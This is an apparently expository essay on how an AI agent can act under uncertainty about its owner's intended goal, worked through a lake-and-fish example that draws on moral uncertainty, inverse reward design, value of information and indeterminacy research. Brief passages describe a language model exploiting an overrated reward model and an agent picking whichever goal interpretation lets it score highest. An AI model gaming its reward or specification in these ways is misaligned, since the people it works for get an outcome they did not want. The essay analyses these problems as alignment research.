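Suppose the owner had asked for a "healthy" lake, and the designers had learned two separate scores for health, one from people who ignore lampreys and one from people who value them. Each score can be used to rank lakes and to compare the sizes of improvements as ratios, but its zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of Celsius and Fahrenheit. If the scores match the numbers in the table, choosing X depends on treating a point on one score as equal to a point on the other. Shrinking the second score's unit by 6% would make Y the better choice.

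Cases on which the scores agree may show how to convert between them. If both give identical numbers to every familiar lake, the agent can use the difference between two familiar lakes' scores as a common unit. Agreement about proportions isn't enough, as MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They compare utilitarianism, which adds up wellbeing, with prioritarianism, which gives more weight to the worse off. If wellbeing is measured in years of life, and the prioritarian value of a life is the square root of its length, then on both theories saving two people of the same age is twice as good as saving one. If each person has lived 16 years and would gain nine more, saving one is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to a utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. If each has already lived 64 years, it equals about 17.

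For theories with no common unit, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord propose dividing each theory's values by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. On the lake, the values 0, 10 and 20 have a standard deviation of 8.16, and the values 0, 10 and −50 have one of 26.2. The scores are then

X: 0.85 × 10/8.16 + 0.15 × 10/26.2 ≈ 1.10,

Y: 0.85 × 20/8.16 − 0.15 × 50/26.2 ≈ 1.80,

so the agent chooses Y.

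Equalising the theories' standard deviations is meant to give each theory "equal say" for a given credence. A theory that rates all options the same can't affect the decision. If each theory is a point with one coordinate per option, its distance from the nearest such indifferent theory is proportional to its standard deviation, so theories with equal deviations have equal influence. Ted Lockhart had earlier proposed equalising the gap between each theory's best and worst options instead. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object with the case of Sophie, who is 99% sure of a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is ten billion people living in agony, and 1% sure of a theory that forbids all lying. Lockhart's method treats a lie under the second theory as being as bad as that outcome is under the first, so Sophie may not lie to a murderer to save her family.

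Normalising would be a mistake in the original fish-counting problem because it discards the fact that far more fish are at stake if lampreys count. Y's score would never fall below about 1.76, however many lampreys the chemical killed, because each extra death also widens the spread by which the agent divides. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord intend the method only for cases where no fact makes the stakes higher on one theory than on another.

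Even there, the agent's choice depends on which options it counts. Suppose there is also an option Z, worth −100 on the score that ignores lampreys and 0 on the other. Nobody would choose Z, but including it widens the spread of the score that ignores lampreys and so weakens that score's influence. X now scores 0.24 and Y 0.03, so the agent switches to X. Normalising over every conceivable option would prevent such reversals, but nobody could carry out the calculation. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord therefore prefer to normalise over only the options at hand, though they say they aren't confident in this choice.

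Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* raises the more serious problem that normalising by variance can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory the agent takes seriously. This can happen with the credences of 0.85 and 0.15. Suppose one job raises the score that ignores lampreys by 1 and lowers the other by 10, and a later job does the reverse. Each time, the agent could also do nothing, or take a dreadful third option that lowers by 100 the score the job would lower by 10 and leaves the other unchanged. The dreadful option increases the variance of that score, so normalising shrinks the loss of 10 enough that the agent accepts both jobs. It ends up 9 points worse off on both scores than if it had done nothing twice.

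### Why the best-looking action is often overrated

An agent that acts on the translation it thinks most likely expects 20 more fish from Y, but the average gain across all the translations, weighted by its own credences, is 9.5. Such shortfalls tend to be larger when the agent has more options.

Suppose every available job would really add 10 fish, and a translation's estimate for each job has a random error with a standard deviation of 5. The highest estimate will be about 18 fish among 10 jobs, 23 among 100, and 34 among a million, but the agent will get 10 fish in every case. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but choosing the job with the highest estimate tends to select one that was overestimated.

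*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern in language model training. Developers train a language model to give answers that a reward model scores highly. As training continues, the scores diverge from those of a stronger reward model that stands in for human judgement, because the language model has found answers that the weaker reward model overrates.

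An agent that knew how large its errors were could correct for this by discounting estimates that look too good. Averaging several candidates also helps if their errors are independent, though it doesn't remove errors that all the candidates share. With independent errors, averaging four candidates would halve the typical error, and the best of 100 jobs would appear to add about 16 fish instead of 23.

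### Treating the stated goal as evidence

An agent also needs a way to set its credences. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the reward a designer wrote as evidence about what she wanted in the situations she had in mind. In the paper's example, she programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive through it.

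Let w′ be the weights she wrote for each kind of terrain, and w the weights that would express what she wanted. The model assumes that

P(w′ | w) ∝ exp(k · w·f),

where f records how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows w′ on the training map, and k measures how good she is at writing rewards. Rewards that lead to good behaviour on that map are therefore more probable. Because the map contains no lava, her reward says nothing about the weight on lava, and the robot's beliefs about it stay as wide as they were at the start. The robot draws a sample of candidate weights from its beliefs and plans the route with the best worst case. In tests on maps with 5% lava, this robot crossed lava less often than one that took the reward literally. It still avoided lava when it had no sensor for it and saw only raw measurements, although every method did worse when the reward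 depended on a classifier that knew only dirt, grass and the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed that worst-case planning needs a shared zero as well as a shared unit. The lake shows why. Count all the fish in it instead of the change:

| | If lampreys don't count | If lampreys count | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| X | 210 | 310 | 210 |
| Y | 220 | 250 | 220 |

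The worst-case rule now picks Y. The value of each job under each translation hasn't changed, and X still has the higher expected value by half a fish. The worst case has changed because the lake starts with more fish if lampreys count. To avoid causing losses, an agent should measure from what would happen if it did nothing. In the robot's case, three reference points gave noticeably different results. The average terrain on the training map worked best, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute to how closely their test maps resembled the training map.

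### How much caution, and what it costs

Expected value and the worst case are the two ends of a scale. Hahami and colleagues express the whole scale in one formula. Imagine an opponent who can move probability towards the translations on which an action does badly, but pays a price for moving it. With credences pᵢ and values Vᵢ(a), the action is then worth

−β ln Σᵢ pᵢ exp(−Vᵢ(a)/β),

where β sets the price. A very high price gives the expected value and a very low one gives the worst case. For Y the result is 9.5 at the high end, 5.8 at β = 100 and −31 at β = 10, and it approaches −50 as β goes to zero. X is worth 10 throughout, because the translations agree about it.

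A common shortcut subtracts a penalty for variance, giving the mean minus σ²/2β. This is exact when the possible values follow a bell curve, but Y's don't. At β = 1 the shortcut puts Y at −303, though no translation rates it below −50. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) instead multiplies each translation's weight by a factor that grows as its rating of the action falls, then averages the ratings. With the same factor and β = 100, the weight on "lampreys count" rises from 0.15 to 0.26 when the agent evaluates Y, and Y is worth about 1.6. The weights stay at their old values for X. Since they now depend on the action being evaluated, they express caution about particular actions and are no longer credences.

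*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a penalty for uncertainty changes a plan. A simulated agent has learned the rewards of most squares on a grid, but the shortest route to the goal crosses a square whose reward the agent doesn't know. When the agent plans with average rewards, it values the short route at 8.0 and the longer one at 5.2. When it subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, the short route's value falls to 2.7 and the agent takes the longer one.

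Going round the unknown square is wise if it is lava but wasteful otherwise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as carefully as it avoids lava. *UBP2* (2026) found that this kind of caution can reduce performance in simulated robot arms that learned what to do from preferences. Penalising uncertain plans after training cut the success rate from 86% to 51% on one task, from 78% to 31% on another and from 36% to 6% on a third, and barely changed it on a fourth. The suggested explanation is that uncertainty in this system indicated what was worth exploring and was a poor guide to danger. An agent has the same problem if it penalises disagreement about jobs that couldn't do much harm.

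A system can instead randomise its choice among the actions that different candidate translations favour. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a system learns to give each action a probability proportional to the weight of the reward functions that favour it. This method coped better with noisy rewards than cautious averaging did. It suits a system that will produce many answers for people to choose from. For a single decision about a lake, it would mean choosing Y with probability 0.85 and X with probability 0.15. The expected value is 9.6, which is worse than choosing X for certain, and there is a 13% chance of killing 70 lampreys that count.

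### Asking first

If the owner can be reached after all, the agent should work out how much her answer would increase its expected gain. With probability 0.85 she will say that lampreys don't count, and the agent will choose Y and gain 20. Otherwise it will choose X and gain 10. The expected gain is 18.5 fish, compared with 10 for acting now, so her answer adds 8.5. If asking reduces the gain by the equivalent of one fish, the agent can still expect 17.5, more than it gets from any rule that acts without asking. *Value of Information* (2026) uses this increase, minus the loss from asking, to decide whether a language model should keep asking a user questions or commit to an action.

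Asking can beat X even if her answers are sometimes wrong. If she reports her intention correctly with probability a, asking yields 17.5a + 1 before subtracting the loss from asking. When that loss is 1, asking beats X if she is right more than 57% of the time.

The value of an answer is different from the amount of uncertainty it removes. Learning whether lampreys count gives the agent 0.61 bits of information. If the chemical added only 5 trout, the answer would still provide 0.61 bits, but it would be worthless because X would be the best job either way.

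*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that makes this comparison. A language model lists several things the user might mean and weighs them against the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement is large enough to justify asking. On a set of household tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences. An assistant that the researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The new assistant did about six points better than one that always asked. Another language model played the users, so the results don't show how well real people would tolerate or answer the questions.

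Sometimes it is better to act and let the user object. Suppose Y traps the lampreys in a tank instead of killing them. If the owner protests, the agent can release them and clear the gravel, which reduces the value of the outcome by c. Acting first is then worth 0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (10 − c), which is more than asking first if c is below about 6.7. This calculation assumes that the owner will look in the tank and so have a chance to object. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that their assistant often chose to act first when users could easily correct its answers.

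### When no translation is correct

So far, 0.15 has been the probability that the owner meant to include lampreys. If she never had a purpose that settles whether to include them, the choice of translation is indeterminate, as it was with Newton's "mass". In that case, 0.15 is only the weight the agent has given to one translation.

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, studies this with a story about personal survival. Alpha, who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine called the Cabinet. Someone called Omega will come out, and no fact will settle whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers to take some of Alpha's money now and give Omega far more later. Investing is worth 100 to Alpha if he is Omega and −100 if he isn't, while refusing is worth 10 if he is and −90 if he isn't. If the machine simply gave Alpha a 50% chance of survival, investing would have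 an expected value of 0 and refusing −40, so he should invest. With the Cabinet, the values are the same, but Alpha has no probabilities to weight them by.

Williams starts from supervaluation, a theory of vague language in which a claim is settled only if it comes out the same on every admissible way of making its vague terms precise. In the lake case, X is better than doing nothing on both translations, so that claim is settled. Whether Y is better than X remains open, because Y is better on one translation but not on the other. The agent may therefore do X or Y, but may not do nothing. A worst-case planner would also rule out Y, but it would have to justify that caution by something other than the risk of being wrong about what the word means.

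An agent could still assign weights to the admissible translations and switch to Y if the number of extra trout were large enough. Williams describes this pattern for Alpha, who would invest if the prize were high enough, and argues that it fits best with theories on which truth comes in degrees. He also develops an alternative in which Alpha settles the question arbitrarily, perhaps differently from an identical person in the same position, but is then bound by that answer.

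Being bound by an earlier choice matters because a series of arbitrary choices can add up to a loss on every score. The two jobs each gain 1 on one score and lose 10 on the other. An agent that favours a different score each time accepts both jobs and loses 9 on each score. If it keeps to the score it favoured first, it accepts only one job, and that score, at least, ends up higher. Sarah Moss, in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, raises objections to Williams's theory and argues that no norm of rationality essentially concerns more than one time. On her view, a past whim can't by itself oblige anyone now. An artificial agent could partly avoid the dispute by writing its earlier choice into its current goal, which would give it a present reason to follow that choice.

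The other option is for someone to stipulate a standard. If the owner declares that lampreys count from now on, only one translation remains and X is best. Everyone can then know the rule in advance and hold the agent to it, even though the owner hasn't discovered what she meant all along. The agent shouldn't set the standard itself, because if it may pick whichever admissible translation lets it score highest, it will decide that lampreys don't count and use the chemical.

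A standard can also cover borderline cases in general, so that the owner doesn't have to rule on each animal. In *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017), Williams imagines someone who was drunk enough at a party that it is unclear whether he promised to vote for Mary. A moral code could include the rule that a borderline promise never outweighs other considerations, or the stricter rule that if an outcome is wrong to bring about, so is anything that isn't clearly different from it. For the lake, the stricter rule forbids Y, so the veto rule has a use even where there is no hidden fact to be careful about. Williams also considers a donor choosing between a charity for the homeless and one for the arts, and holds that no fact determines how much art is worth a night's shelter. There may likewise be no fact about how to weigh the two scores for a healthy lake against each other. Dividing by the standard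 deviation would then be another standard that somebody has to choose.

### When the right translation is missing

Suppose the trout are an introduced species that eats the lake's native minnows, and by "fish" the owner meant the minnows. Neither of the agent's translations matches that meaning. Whether the agent uses expected value, the worst case or the veto rule, it chooses X, which adds trout. Asking the owner whether lampreys count makes things worse, because the owner truthfully says no and the agent then chooses Y, which adds twice as many trout.

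All the rules in this section share this weakness. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If their robot described terrain only by its colour values, probably no weighting of those values would express what the designer wanted.

One reply is to reserve some credence for "none of these". This can change the agent's choice only if the agent also gives its actions different values for the case where no translation is right. Suppose it reserves 0.05, scales the other credences down to match, and assumes that in this case any interference with the lake loses L fish. Then X is worth 9.5 − 0.05L, and doing nothing is better once L exceeds 190. L is a guess about harms that nobody has described, so choosing it amounts to choosing how timid the agent will be. A worst-case planner would do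 nothing for any positive L, which doesn't help if the lake is silting up and doing nothing is also harmful.

The reserved credence is more useful when it changes which questions the agent asks. The answer to "Do lampreys count?" can only shift credence among translations already on the list, while the answer to "What would you dislike about a lake full of trout?" might add a new one. The assistant that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built can use such answers because a language model generates a fresh set of possible intentions as the conversation goes on. It can still consider only the intentions that the model generates.

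In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can consult a mentor in a setting where some mistakes are irreparable. The agent tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe. They prove that, in general, it must either keep consulting the mentor for ever or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless, the agent can ask at a rate that falls towards zero and still avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor would. That condition again requires the right answer to lie within a known class.

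*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes an agent that acts alone in situations close to ones it has already asked about, and asks for help in all others. The agent has to measure how close two situations are using its own features. If those features record the number of trout but nothing about minnows, a lake where the minnows are dying out will look familiar, and the agent won't ask for help.

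Keeping actions reversible gives people time to notice mistakes nobody anticipated. The agent could treat one inlet with the chemical before the whole lake. At a tenth of the scale, it could lose at most 5 fish on either translation. An owner who sees the trout spreading into the inlet may also mention the minnows for the first time. A trial won't reveal harms that appear only at full scale or after many years.

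The agent also needs a concept of reversal, which is itself part of its ontology. After killing 70 lampreys, it could restore the count by bringing in 70 from another lake. But if the owner valued the population that had lived in the lake since the ice age, this would not reverse the loss.
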